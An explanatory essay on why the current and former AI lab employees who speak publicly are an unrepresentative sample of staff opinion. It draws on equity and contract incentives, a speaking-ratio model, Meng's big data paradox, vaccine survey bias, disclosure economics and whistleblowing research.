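# Selection effects in which AI lab employees speak publicly

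## Who could speak about a frontier lab, and who does

Frontier AI labs are the companies that build the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini respectively. All three publish research and product announcements but keep most of their internal workings private. Outsiders who want to know how such a company handles risk, or what its staff think of it, rely mostly on the small number of current and former employees who have described or judged it in public. From here on, "speaker" means any such person, named or anonymous.

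People who speak publicly about a lab where they have worked wanted to speak, were free to do so (or took the risk anyway), and had someone to carry their words to an audience. They are therefore not a random sample of everyone who has worked there. Statisticians call it a selection effect when how people come to an observer's attention is related to what the observer wants to measure. Such a sample can mislead even if everyone in it tells the truth.

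Suppose a reader who wants to know what an AI company is like finds a resignation letter in which a researcher calls it reckless, a podcast interview in which an engineer describes a thoughtful and happy workplace, and an open letter with a dozen signatures. This example is close to a real case. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly attacked the company's safety practices. Several colleagues who still worked there endorsed the criticism. Everyone involved may be sincere and well informed, but the reader still does not know how many other colleagues agreed, how many thought Coxon was wrong, and how many had no strong view.

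### Current staff, recent leavers and the long departed

Current staff know the company as it is today, or at least their own part of it, but many have nothing to compare it with. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median Anthropic employee has been there for roughly nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). If this outsider's estimate is close to right, about half the staff cannot say from experience whether the company has become more or less careful over the past two years.

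Current staff also have the most to lose, because speaking out can put their salary, unvested equity, and colleagues' goodwill at risk. But the risk is very uneven. Curi describes elite researchers who are so scarce that they hold real power over their employers, and who post about the AI race on X under "largely freewheeling" company policies. A recruiter or a junior engineer has no such protection. There are limits even at OpenAI, which fired three employees at the start of October 2026. Curi treats the firings as a sign of how much dissent the company will tolerate, but OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information, so the case is weak evidence that it punishes criticism itself.

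People who recently left a lab know nearly as much as current staff and can no longer be fired. But they may still own shares in the company or have signed contracts that outlast their employment, and many will want to work for another lab in a small industry. Their knowledge also becomes outdated quickly.

People who left a company years ago are often the freest to talk, and they can describe how it began and what its founders promised, but they are poor sources on its present state. Google DeepMind, for example, changed quickly in 2026. In August, Google was gathering its AI leadership in California, and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had moved into a strategic chairman's role, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). Weeks later, Google planned to move a team of roughly 90 people who work on AI responsibility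 out of DeepMind and into the department that handles lobbying and public policy, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). An accurate account of DeepMind's safety work from someone who left in 2025 may therefore be out of date.

Any cutoff between recent leavers and people who left long ago is arbitrary, but twelve months is already a long time at a company that multiplies in size every couple of years.

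### How many people could have spoken

Any count of speakers needs to be compared with the number of people who could have spoken. That number is easiest to find for Anthropic, because the company had to publish its headcount to sell shares to the public. The company had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026).

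Twelve public critics would be about one in 78 employees at the end of 2024, but only about one in 440 in September 2026. More than four in five current employees arrived after 2024, even assuming that nobody from the earlier group has left.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both employ thousands of people, but reliable totals are much harder to find. Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, reported that accounts for OpenAI's British subsidiary show an average of 110 staff in 2025. That figure covers one national office, so it can be used only to calculate the share of that office's staff who speak publicly. DeepMind's total is harder still to find because its parent company, Alphabet, reports headcount only for the whole group. The 90 people on the responsibility team are a usable denominator only for claims about that team.

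Headcounts, including Anthropic's, also cover only the people employed on a single day. They omit former employees, who write a large share of the public criticism, so a headcount isn't enough to calculate what fraction of former employees speak publicly. That requires the number of people who have left.

### What employees own and what they sign

Money and contracts both affect who talks, and both come with some vocabulary.

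Equity is part-ownership of the company. Labs pay much of their compensation in equity, usually as options (the right to buy shares later at a price fixed in advance) or restricted stock units (a promise to hand over shares once certain conditions hold). Anthropic sold stock to the public in November 2026 at $83 a share. EconoTimes calculated in *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) that, at that price, the shares behind Anthropic's outstanding options and stock units had a gross value of about $232.5 billion, or about $43.9 million per employee. This sum is behind stories such as *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026). It is easy to misread because a gross value doesn't subtract what option holders must pay to buy their shares. The figure per employee is also a mean, which a few early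 employees with enormous holdings can pull far above what a typical recent hire owns.

Vesting is the schedule on which employees come to own the equity they were promised. A common arrangement in Silicon Valley runs for four years and begins with a cliff, the first vesting date, and anyone who leaves before it keeps no shares. Under this arrangement, an employee with a grant of 4,800 shares and a one-year cliff would leave with nothing after eleven months but with 1,200 shares after twelve, and would gain 100 more for each further month they stayed. An employee who has grown unhappy by month ten therefore has a strong financial reason to say nothing until month twelve. Not everyone faces these terms, and Curi lists favourable vesting schedules among the perks that top researchers enjoy.

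Shares in a private company have no open market, so employees usually have to wait to sell until the company arranges a tender offer, in which they may sell some of their shares to investors. According to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, Anthropic launched a tender offer of $5 billion to $6 billion in February 2026 and opened it to former as well as current employees. Former employees can therefore remain financially tied to a lab long after they leave.

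The public listing weakened these ties but did not end them. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and staff could sell 10% of their holdings that day (Dina, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, 2026). Insiders could not yet sell billions of other shares, and the price fell from $111.50 at the first day's opening to $88.30 at the next day's close (MarketWatch, *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO*, 2026). A person who holds shares they cannot sell has some reason to care about the company's reputation, whatever they privately think of it.

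Ordinary pay matters as well. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) puts the company's average compensation cost at $106,920 per employee per month in the third quarter of 2026. This figure is the company's recorded expense, including stock, rather than what employees actually receive. As a rough estimate, though, an average employee who resigns in protest three months earlier than planned gives up about $320,000. At OpenAI's British arm, the equivalent cost in 2025 was about £2.3 million per person for the year, according to Ingham. Some people leave despite such sums. Kabir also mentions a researcher who left Meta after a year, having been recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion.

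Contracts also restrict what people can say about a lab. A nondisparagement clause forbids criticism of the company, even if it is true. A former employee bound only by this clause could call the leadership wise but not careless, even if the whole argument rested on published documents. A confidentiality clause forbids revealing non-public information, whether or not it flatters the company. Someone bound only by this clause could call the leadership careless but could not cite the unpublished test result that led them to think so.

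In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind said in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. In *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, the technology newsletter Platformer found their charges thin and noted that the agreements might explain why. That is plausible, but the charges would also be thin if the signatories had little concrete to report, and a reader of the letter can't tell the two explanations apart.

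### Claims that something exists and claims about how common it is

How much any of this should worry a reader depends on what the speaker is claiming.

An existence claim is a claim that something happened or that something exists. The group behind the 2024 letter supplied a clear case: OpenAI, they said, had asked departing employees to sign restrictive nondisparagement agreements. One genuine copy of such an agreement is enough to prove that the company used it. It does not matter whether the person who produces the copy is bitter, or unusual, or the only one of several thousand colleagues to come forward. OpenAI, for its part, said that it was removing some of the more onerous language from its agreements, which it could hardly have done had there been none. (What those agreements contained, and how they bore on equity, is a longer story.)

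A prevalence claim is a claim about how common a view or practice is across the staff. The same Platformer article contains one, that most OpenAI employees "seem content". Its support is that jobs at OpenAI remain highly sought after, but this is evidence about applicants, who have not worked there yet. The claim may well have been true, but confirming or refuting it would have taken a survey or an adequate substitute, and a handful of conversations with insiders is neither. Thirteen signatures likewise don't show that OpenAI's staff as a whole are alarmed.

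Selection mainly threatens prevalence claims. It also affects existence claims somewhat, because it influences which facts become public, and silence about a practice is poor evidence that the practice is absent. An existence claim can also simply be false. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the letter's organisers, said that some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. Sampling theory can't settle that dispute, which requires checking the facts about Bing.

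A sentence like Kokotajlo's, that "some employees believed" something, is true if three people believed it, but readers tend to take it as a description of the mood of the company. Likewise, colleagues' endorsements of Coxon's criticism show that several people inside Anthropic shared it, but not whether ten or two thousand did.

### Between holding a view and being heard

An employee's opinion has to pass through several filters before it reaches the public.

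The earliest selection effect comes from the decision to stay or leave. If dissatisfied people leave faster than satisfied ones, which is known as differential exit, the remaining workforce grows more content without anyone changing their mind. Interviews with current staff will then overstate satisfaction, and interviews with former staff will understate it. But many people leave for reasons other than disapproval. The Straits Times reported that some of Google's London AI staff left as power shifted to California, and a person may leave over such a shift while still thinking well of the company.

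Next, the person must be allowed to speak. Nondisparagement clauses restrict only criticism, so they bias the public record in the company's favour. Confidentiality clauses limit what everyone can say, but they probably restrict critics more, because accusations need evidence more than praise does.

Unvested equity and the fear of becoming unemployable deter critics who would otherwise be free to talk. Once they have sold that equity, however, the money can make them much more independent. The public record therefore probably leans towards senior and already wealthy people, whose views may differ from those of the wider staff in ways that have little to do with whether they support the company.

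People must also want to speak. Someone who believes their employer is endangering the public has a strong motive to say so, while a contented engineer has no comparable reason to write about the job. This filter favours critics, but employees also have reasons to praise the company in public, such as pride, recruitment and the value of their own shares.

Finally, somebody has to report what they say. Journalists tend to cover resignations that come with an accusation more than those made for family reasons. They also have their own leanings, and the journalist who wrote the Platformer article acknowledged a natural sympathy for insiders who warn of problems that have not happened yet. Companies, on the other hand, have press offices and can offer happy employees for interviews whenever they like.

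These filters do not all bias the public record in the same direction. The record exaggerates discontent if critics speak at a higher rate than contented staff, and understates it if they speak at a lower rate. A lab's defenders often say that only the disgruntled talk, while its opponents often say that for every critic who talks, ten dare not. Both are claims about which filters are strongest at a particular company in a particular period, and both need evidence before anyone uses them to adjust for bias in the record.

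## How unequal speaking rates distort the public record

Critics may make up a larger or smaller share of a lab's public speakers than of its staff. The difference can be calculated using the speaking ratio, which is the critics' speaking rate divided by that of contented staff. A group's speaking rate is the share of its members who speak publicly in a given period.

A hypothetical company has 1,000 employees, of whom 200 are critics and 800 are contented. (Real companies also employ people with no strong view, whom this example leaves out.) Over a year, 5% of the critics and 0.5% of the contented staff speak publicly. That gives 10 critical speakers and 4 contented ones, so critics make up 71% of the speakers but only 20% of the staff.

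The general rule is easiest to see in odds, meaning the number of critics for each contented person. Among the staff the odds are 200 to 800, or 0.25. The speaking ratio is 5% divided by 0.5%, or 10. Multiplying the two gives 2.5, which is the 10 to 4 found among the speakers:

odds that a speaker is a critic = odds that an employee is a critic × speaking ratio

To derive this, let N be the number of staff, p the share who are critics, and a and b the speaking rates of critics and contented staff. Then pNa critics and (1 − p)Nb contented staff speak. Dividing the first number by the second cancels N and gives p/(1 − p) times a/b, which is Bayes' theorem in odds form.

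The table applies the rule to three workforces and gives the percentage of speakers who are critics.

| Critics among staff | Ratio 0.1 | Ratio 1 | Ratio 3 | Ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 5% | 14% | 34% |
| 20% | 2% | 20% | 43% | 71% |
| 50% | 9% | 50% | 75% | 91% |

Only the ratio of the two rates matters, not how high they are. A talkative company where 50% of critics and 5% of contented staff speak would produce 140 speakers instead of 14, and 71% of them would still be critics. The table also shows why a reader who sees only the speakers can't simply read off the mood of the staff. Critics could be 71% of speakers because most of the staff are unhappy and everyone speaks at the same rate, or because a fifth of them are unhappy and speak ten times as often. (Working backwards from speakers to staff needs some outside information about the ratio, and a later section takes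 that up.)

### When two filters cancel

Now suppose the company enforces a nondisparagement clause, and the critics' speaking rate falls from 5% to 0.5%. One critic and the same four contented staff speak, so critics make up 20% of the speakers, which is also their share of the workforce.

The speaking ratio is the product of the effects of each filter. In this example, critics are ten times as likely as contented staff to want to speak, but the clause cuts the number of critics who do to a tenth, so the two effects happen to cancel and the ratio is 1. If journalists were also three times as likely to quote a critic, the ratio would be 3 and critics would be 43% of the people quoted. Nothing guarantees that contracts and motives will offset each other, and an outsider looking at five speakers can't tell whether they did.

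If the company later drops the clause, the critics' share of speakers rises from 20% to 71%, although nobody has changed their mind. Newspapers would reasonably report a wave of dissent, and readers could easily conclude that morale had collapsed.

Five speakers are also too few to reliably estimate employees' opinions, even when the ratio is 1. If each of the 200 critics independently has a 0.5% chance of speaking in a given year, then no critic speaks in about 37% of years, and two or more speak in about 26%. The same company could therefore look unanimous one year and a third critical the next, with no change in its employees' opinions or contract. Small counts vary even more if critics don't speak independently, and they can speak in clusters, as Coxon and several colleagues did at Anthropic.

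### Why more speakers do not cure the bias

It is tempting to think that the problem goes away once enough people have spoken. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out exactly when it does. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that the error of any sample average is the product of three quantities:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

For a lab, the error is critics' share of the employees who speak publicly minus their share of all staff.

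- ρ (rho), which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation across all employees between being a critic and having spoken. It is zero if critics and contented staff speak at the same rate, and positive if critics speak more.
- f is the fraction of the staff who have spoken. The term containing it shrinks as more people speak, and reaches zero when everyone has.
- σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of opinion among the staff, a measure of how divided they are. For a yes-or-no question it equals √(p(1 − p)), which is largest when the staff split evenly.

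In the original example, 14 of 1,000 people speak, so f is 0.014 and the middle term is about 8.4. Critics make up 20% of the 1,000, so σ is 0.4. The correlation ρ is about 0.153. The product of the three terms is 0.514, the gap between 71.4% and 20%.

If both groups spoke ten times as often, there would be 140 speakers. The middle term would fall to about 2.5, but ρ would rise to about 0.52, so the error would remain 51 percentage points. A careless analyst would nevertheless be more confident in the result, a problem Meng calls the Big Data Paradox ("the bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves"). The usual 95% margin of error, which assumes a random sample, would shrink from about 24 points either way for 14 speakers to about 7.5 for 140, but the range would still be centered on the same wrong answer.

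Meng also expresses this distortion as an effective sample size, the number of randomly chosen people who would give an estimate with the same typical error. For the 14 speakers in the example, it is about 0.6, so asking one random employee and assuming that everyone agrees with them would, on average, be slightly less misleading than treating the speakers as a cross-section. Fifty randomly chosen employees would usually give a figure within about 11 points of the truth, if they all answered honestly.

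The identity follows from algebra alone, so it holds for any group of speakers, however they came forward. But it assumes that speakers say what they think. If a former employee praises the company because a contract forbids saying anything else, that adds a further error.

In practice, ρ can't be estimated from the speakers alone, because estimating it requires a comparison with people who haven't spoken. It can be calculated only when the truth about the whole population is known, as it is after an election. Using a large survey of voters in the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for Donald Trump's supporters, who were very slightly less likely to report their preference. With a correlation of that size, the stated preferences of 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be no more accurate than a random sample of about 400.

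Coverage does help when it is nearly complete. Meng compared a self-reported dataset covering 80% of a population with a survey that sampled 1%, in which 60% of those approached answered. The larger dataset gives the better estimate as long as its correlation between whether people respond and what they answer is less than about 26 times the survey's. So if four-fifths of a lab's staff signed a statement, that would be strong evidence of what the staff were willing to sign. If the number of critics at a company of several thousand grew from a dozen to a hundred, coverage would still be far lower than that.

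### A test with vaccine surveys

The best demonstration comes from US surveys in early 2021 that asked adults whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, Nature, 2021) compared three of these surveys with the count of doses kept by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

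| Survey | Typical number of responses | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 percentage points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | 14 percentage points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 percentage points |

The smallest survey did best by far. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves, while the Delphi–Facebook intervals were so narrow that they had almost no chance of containing it. In April 2021, Delphi–Facebook's 250,000 weekly responses had an effective sample size of less than 10. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) reports a similar result in India, where a survey with a median of 25,000 responses estimated vaccination less accurately than one with a median of 2,700.

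Both of the large American surveys invited people at random, but very few accepted. Andridge (2023), in *Using Proxy Pattern-Mixture Models to Explain Bias in Estimates*, puts the response rate for the Census survey at 6.6% to 7.8%, and the daily share of invited Facebook users who took part at roughly 0.5% to 1.5%. At those rates, respondents had largely selected themselves. Andridge thinks it plausible that opponents of vaccination were less willing to fill in a survey about the pandemic.

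A modest imbalance in response rates can cause a large error. If 60% of adults had received a vaccine dose, a survey put the figure at 77%, and willingness to answer caused the whole error, then vaccinated people responded only about 2.2 times as often as unvaccinated people. A ratio of 10 between the speaking rates of a lab's critics and its contented staff is illustrative, but a much smaller ratio would still seriously distort the public record.

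Statisticians usually try to correct such samples by weighting, which means counting respondents from under-represented groups more heavily. The Census survey weighted its responses by education, race and other characteristics but still greatly overestimated vaccination, since weighting can't remove the bias if vaccinated people in every educational and racial group are more willing to answer. Weighting a lab's speakers by seniority or team would have the same problem. If critics on every team speak more than their contented colleagues, adjusting the mix of teams leaves that bias in place.

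Andridge tried a more ambitious method. It combines respondents' demographic details into a single score that predicts vaccination, then compares their average score with that of the whole adult population, taken from census data. It then estimates the bias under different assumptions, from one where only demographics affect who responds to one where only vaccination itself does. Andridge found that the resulting range would have revealed the direction of the bias and put useful limits on its size. Outsiders could try this with lab employees only if they knew the make-up of the entire staff and had data on traits that predict opinion reasonably well.

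Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who helped run the Delphi–Facebook survey, objected to the harsh verdict on it in *Big data, big problems*, a response to an earlier draft of the Nature study. They accepted that the survey overestimated vaccination but said they had designed it to detect changes over time and differences between places. A biased survey can do this well if its bias stays roughly constant. By early May, the survey's ranking of the states correlated strongly with the CDC's, at about 0.8 (1 is perfect agreement). A sample of ten people cannot rank fifty states, and matching the survey's performance by summer would have taken a random sample of 15,000 to 20,000.

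They are right about the rankings, and the published version of the Nature study also found strong agreement in May, after weak agreement in March. Trends are a bigger problem. Bradley and colleagues found that both big surveys exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising, because their errors grew from a few percentage points in January to well over ten in May. They add that this could happen even if each person's willingness to respond never changed.

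Unequal speaking rates can exaggerate changes in opinion within a lab. If critics are 10 times as likely to speak publicly as other staff, and their share of the staff rises from 5% to 20%, their share of the speakers rises from 34% to 71%. An increase of 15 percentage points then looks like one of 37, though the direction is right. But if the company changes its contracts or sells shares to the public in the meantime, the ratio between the speaking rates may also change, and then even the direction is in doubt. Comparisons between two labs have the same problem, since critics may find it much easier to speak at one than at the other.

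### What silence means

The great majority of employees at any lab say nothing in public, and both the lab's defenders and its opponents treat that silence as evidence for their side. Defenders say that more people would have spoken up if things were really bad, while opponents say that employees who were happy with the company's conduct would defend it.

Economists have a theory of when silence is revealing, developed for sellers who know more than their customers. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a monopolist who sells apples in closed boxes. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may be vague but may not lie. A seller with 100 apples will say so. Buyers then know that an unlabelled box holds at most 99, so a seller with 99 also gains by labelling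 it. The same reasoning applies to each lower number, until only an empty box goes unlabelled. Buyers therefore take silence to mean that the box is empty, and "at least six apples" to mean exactly six.

Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but can't falsify them. The buyer adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" towards anything left out, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

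This theory can support either side, depending on what a lab employee wants outsiders to believe. An engineer who owns shares and wants the public to trust the company is in the seller's position, so their silence would suggest they have nothing good to report. If a researcher wants to warn the public, their silence would suggest there is nothing to warn about. Nobody can tell which kind of employee is staying silent, so the theory doesn't settle the argument even if all its conditions hold.

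They mostly don't hold. Grossman's seller makes statements that a buyer can check afterwards, such as the number of apples. Grossman contrasts this with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which no patient can verify. "Management takes safety seriously" is like the doctor's claim. A copy of a contract is easier to check, but a confidentiality clause may forbid an employee from showing it to anyone.

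The inference from silence also depends on disclosure being free. *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (Jovanovic, 1982) analyses markets in which sellers must pay to disclose, so only those with good enough news do. The apple example shows how quickly this cost weakens the inference. Suppose that every number of apples from zero to 100 is equally likely, each apple is worth $1, and labelling a box costs $10. Sellers with more than 20 apples label their boxes and the rest don't, so an unlabelled box holds 10 apples on average. (At 20 apples a seller is indifferent, because the $20 price less the $10 cost equals what buyers pay for an unlabelled box.) If labelling costs $30, the cutoff rises to 60 apples and an unlabelled box holds 30 on average. At $50 or more nobody labels a box, so buyers can't learn anything from a missing label.

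A critic inside a lab can lose far more by speaking than a seller spends to label a full box, and gains much less. The seller gets a higher price for the box, but most of the benefit of a truthful warning goes to other people.

The result also fails when the silent person may have nothing to disclose. Milgrom's proof requires that the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back, and Milgrom mentioned relaxing this assumption as a promising extension. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, examined why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. If investors can't be sure that a manager has a forecast, a manager with a bad one can stay silent and look the same to them as a manager who has none.

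In the apple example, suppose labels are free again but half of all sellers have never counted their apples. Sellers who have counted will stay silent if they have fewer than about 41 apples, and an unlabelled box will hold about 41 on average, compared with 50 for all boxes. An unlabelled box is still slightly worse than average, but far from empty. Many lab employees are like the sellers who haven't counted. A recruiter may never have seen a safety evaluation, and many staff are too new to know whether standards have slipped.

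When critics rarely speak publicly, an employee's silence is weak evidence of what that employee thinks. In the original example, 190 of the 200 critics and 796 of the 800 contented staff stay silent, so critics make up 19.3% of silent employees, compared with 20% of all employees. If 90% of critics spoke out, only 20 would remain silent, and the chance that a silent employee was a critic would drop to about 2.5%. The defenders' argument that more people would have spoken up therefore fails when only 5% of critics speak, and works only where critics usually do.

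Some silences are more informative than others. It is at least worth asking why a former head of safety testing won't discuss their old employer if they are known to have seen the results, have sold their shares, have signed no agreement restricting what they can say, and comment freely on every other lab.

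## What organisational research finds about who speaks up

Researchers studied who complains at work long before AI labs existed. In the most useful studies, researchers also counted the people who saw something wrong and kept quiet, which outsiders can't do at OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Leaving instead of complaining

The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), distinguished two responses to an organisation that is getting worse. People can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change the organisation, which he called voice. In a later essay, he explained that he had generally treated exit as requiring no sacrifice, except from people who feel loyal, whereas voice takes time, effort and perhaps money.

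The people who leave first may be the ones who would have complained most effectively. The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman* retells Hirschman's example of the Nigerian railways, which performed badly even though they had to compete with trucks. The customers most likely to complain were businesses with cargo to ship, and they quickly switched to trucks. That left nobody to push the railways' managers to improve, and the managers did not much mind the lost revenue because the government owned and subsidised the railways.

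The same thing can happen to a workforce. If 30% of the 200 critics and 10% of the 800 contented staff at the hypothetical company leave within a year, critics make up 43% of the 140 leavers but only 16% of the 860 people who remain. If 40 of the original critics argued in meetings and 30 of them left, the company has lost three quarters of the critics who argued in meetings, though less than a third of its critics overall.

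Hirschman was mainly concerned with what an organisation loses when its most outspoken members leave. Outsiders trying to learn about the organisation may gain from these departures, because the people who leave may be freer to talk afterwards. Hirschman also saw that exit can come close to voice, as when people dropped out of conventional American society so spectacularly that their leaving amounted to a protest. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was both exit and voice.

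Leaving a lab usually means forfeiting unvested equity. *Taking Voice Seriously*, a later article on Hirschman's ideas, argues that leaders respond to dissatisfaction when members can leave easily and also when they can't leave at all, because trapped people organise. Leaders are less responsive when members can leave, but only with difficulty. A researcher with offers from two rival labs and a large unvested grant is in that position. However, the article is about politics and public services, and its argument may not apply to people who can get another highly paid job within weeks.

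### How many people report what they see

The best evidence on ordinary workplaces is in the Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing The Whistle* (2011). The Board is an independent agency that hears US federal employees' appeals and studies the civil service. In 2010 it sent a survey to almost 72,000 randomly chosen federal employees, and about 42,000 replied. This 58% response rate was far higher than those of the big vaccine surveys.

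About 11% of respondents had personally seen, or obtained direct evidence of, illegal or wasteful activity in their agency during the previous year. The Board asked these respondents whom they had told and allowed more than one answer.

| Response in 2010 | Share of observers |
|---|---|
| Did not report it | 35.0% |
| Told a co-worker | 35.9% |
| Told their immediate supervisor | 33.4% |
| Told a higher-level supervisor | 19.9% |
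| Told the agency's inspector general | 5.1% |
| Told Congress or its staff | 1.8% |
| Told the news media | 0.6% |
| Told an outside advocacy group | 0.6% |

For every observer who went to the news media, more than 50 went to their immediate supervisor. At these rates, a company with 5,300 employees, Anthropic's size in September 2026, would have roughly 590 people a year who saw something wrong. About 200 of them wouldn't report it, and three or four would tell a journalist.

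Among federal employees who had seen wrongdoing, 39% said the most serious case was waste caused by a badly managed programme, and fewer than 5% named a danger to public health or safety. *The role of personality in whistleblowing* (Fischer and colleagues, 2024) summarises research showing that people report serious matters more often than trivial ones, and describes overall reporting rates as low to moderate. In a 2005 survey of US employees more generally, 31% had witnessed unethical conduct by co-workers, and only about half of those reported it to someone in authority.

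That last figure comes from *Making Sense of Whistle-Blowing's Antecedents* (2009), a review of the field by Vadera, Aguilera and Caza. The review uses Janet Near and Marcia Miceli's standard definition of whistleblowing, which covers disclosure of illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices to anyone who may be able to act on it. An accountant who tells a manager about a fraud therefore counts as a whistleblower, even if no outsider hears of it. So most of the whistleblowers in these studies are not speakers in the sense used here.

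The research therefore covers only half of the speaking ratio. It gives a rough idea of how often people with a grievance go public, but not of how often contented employees publicly praise their workplace.

### What happens to people who report

In the Merit Systems Protection Board's 2010 survey of federal employees, 43% of those who made a report said they had been identified as the source. Of these, 44% said that nothing happened to them as a result, 7% that management gave them credit, and 22% that they suffered reprisal. When the Board asked separately about the past year and included threats of reprisal, the share was 36%, almost the same as in 1992. The results were slightly better in the Board's first survey, in 1980. *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government* (1984) reports that 55% of identified reporters in that survey believed nothing had happened to them, and about 11%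 said they got credit.

These numbers are probably too low in one respect, because the Board surveyed current employees and could not reach anyone whose agency had fired them for speaking and never taken them back. The Board noticed this when a puzzling number of respondents said they had lost their jobs in a reprisal, even though they were still employed.

In another respect, these figures may be too high, because they record what employees perceived. An employee may blame a bad appraisal on a report that the manager had forgotten, while a manager may describe a plain reprisal as discipline. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI fired three people, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. All three dispute this, and one says the company complained of too much talking to outside safety organisations, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* by Koch and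 two co-authors (2026), who support AI whistleblowers and are not neutral. In a survey, the three would presumably report a reprisal, and their managers would not.

Perceptions of reprisal still matter to anyone deciding whether to speak. According to the Whistleblowers Blog, which cites a later Board report, perceived reprisal for whistleblowing among federal employees rose from 8.1% in 2010 to 14.3% in 2016.

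### Are whistleblowers disgruntled?

Companies often suggest that employees who criticise them were poor performers, were bitter, or never understood the company. Researchers have tested such claims by comparing whistleblowers with people who saw wrongdoing and did nothing.

According to Vadera and colleagues' review, Miceli and Near found in the Board's 1980 data that whistleblowers tended to perform better at work, have more education and pay, and hold higher positions. Later work on federal employees also linked whistleblowing to high performance and professional status. Several other studies found no connection with performance, education or position. But the evidence in the review does not support the stereotype that whistleblowers are usually an organisation's worst employees.

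One explanation is that senior people who are good at their jobs have more power, and so less to fear from their employer. If so, the public record at AI labs over-represents senior staff for the same reason as in other workplaces.

Vadera and colleagues list job satisfaction and commitment among the factors with inconsistent findings, along with age, gender and tenure. Federal whistleblowers in the Board's 1992 survey reported high satisfaction and commitment, but in a study of 613 management accountants, moderately committed people were the most willing to report. Perhaps people with little commitment don't care enough to report, and those with a great deal can't bear to harm the organisation.

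Tenure better predicts who reports when internal and external reporting are considered separately. Long-serving employees are more likely to report internally and newcomers externally, although several studies found no relationship. In 63 legal cases about wrongful firing, shorter tenure was associated with external whistleblowing. Newcomers may not know the internal channels and have had little time to build the standing that gets a complaint heard.

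At a lab where the median employee may have been there for nine months, this could mean that employees take more concerns outside the company than they would at an older company with the same problems. But many newcomers at a lab haven't reached their vesting cliff, which gives them a reason to stay quiet that a new federal employee doesn't have.

Most whistleblowers also try to fix the problem internally first. In one of the Board's early surveys, 78% of employees who reported something told their immediate supervisor, and about 32% told both the supervisor and someone higher up. A public accusation may therefore follow a long internal argument, and some of its bitterness may have started during that argument.

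A whistleblower can also act out of both resentment and principle. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) judged that at least 87% of the whistleblowers they studied acted partly for moral reasons, and that at least a third also had a grudge.

### What people say they would do

Many studies of whistleblowing ask people, often students, whether they would report an imaginary fraud, and don't observe any actual whistleblowing. In *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005) checked how far such answers can be trusted. Their meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies, used 193 correlations from 26 samples totalling 18,781 people.

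Characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were all more strongly related to whether people intended to report than to whether they had reported. Knowing someone's attitudes and circumstances therefore helps more in predicting what they will say on a questionnaire than what they will do. This does not tell us what fraction of people who say they would report go on to do so. Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action*, complained that researchers kept repeating the worry that hypothetical answers may not match behaviour, but hardly anyone had tested it.

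People may understate how much money influences their decision to report. In the 2010 federal survey, only 16% of employees said that a possible cash award would be important to that decision. But *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) suggests that large rewards matter a great deal in practice.

"Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" examined 216 alleged frauds at US companies with more than $750 million in assets. The cases came from 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004, after small companies, foreign companies and weak cases were excluded. The paper used press searches, which produced about 800 articles per case, to identify who first exposed each fraud. Employees did so in 17% of cases, more often than auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main US financial regulator (7%).

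US law lets people who expose fraud against the government collect 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Such rewards are most likely in healthcare, because the government pays for much of it. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds but 14% of those in other industries, and the gap remained after Dyck and colleagues adjusted for other differences between industries. Successful claimants in their sample collected $46.7 million on average. By contrast, the researchers found no sign that the legal protection for employees introduced after the Enron scandal made any difference.

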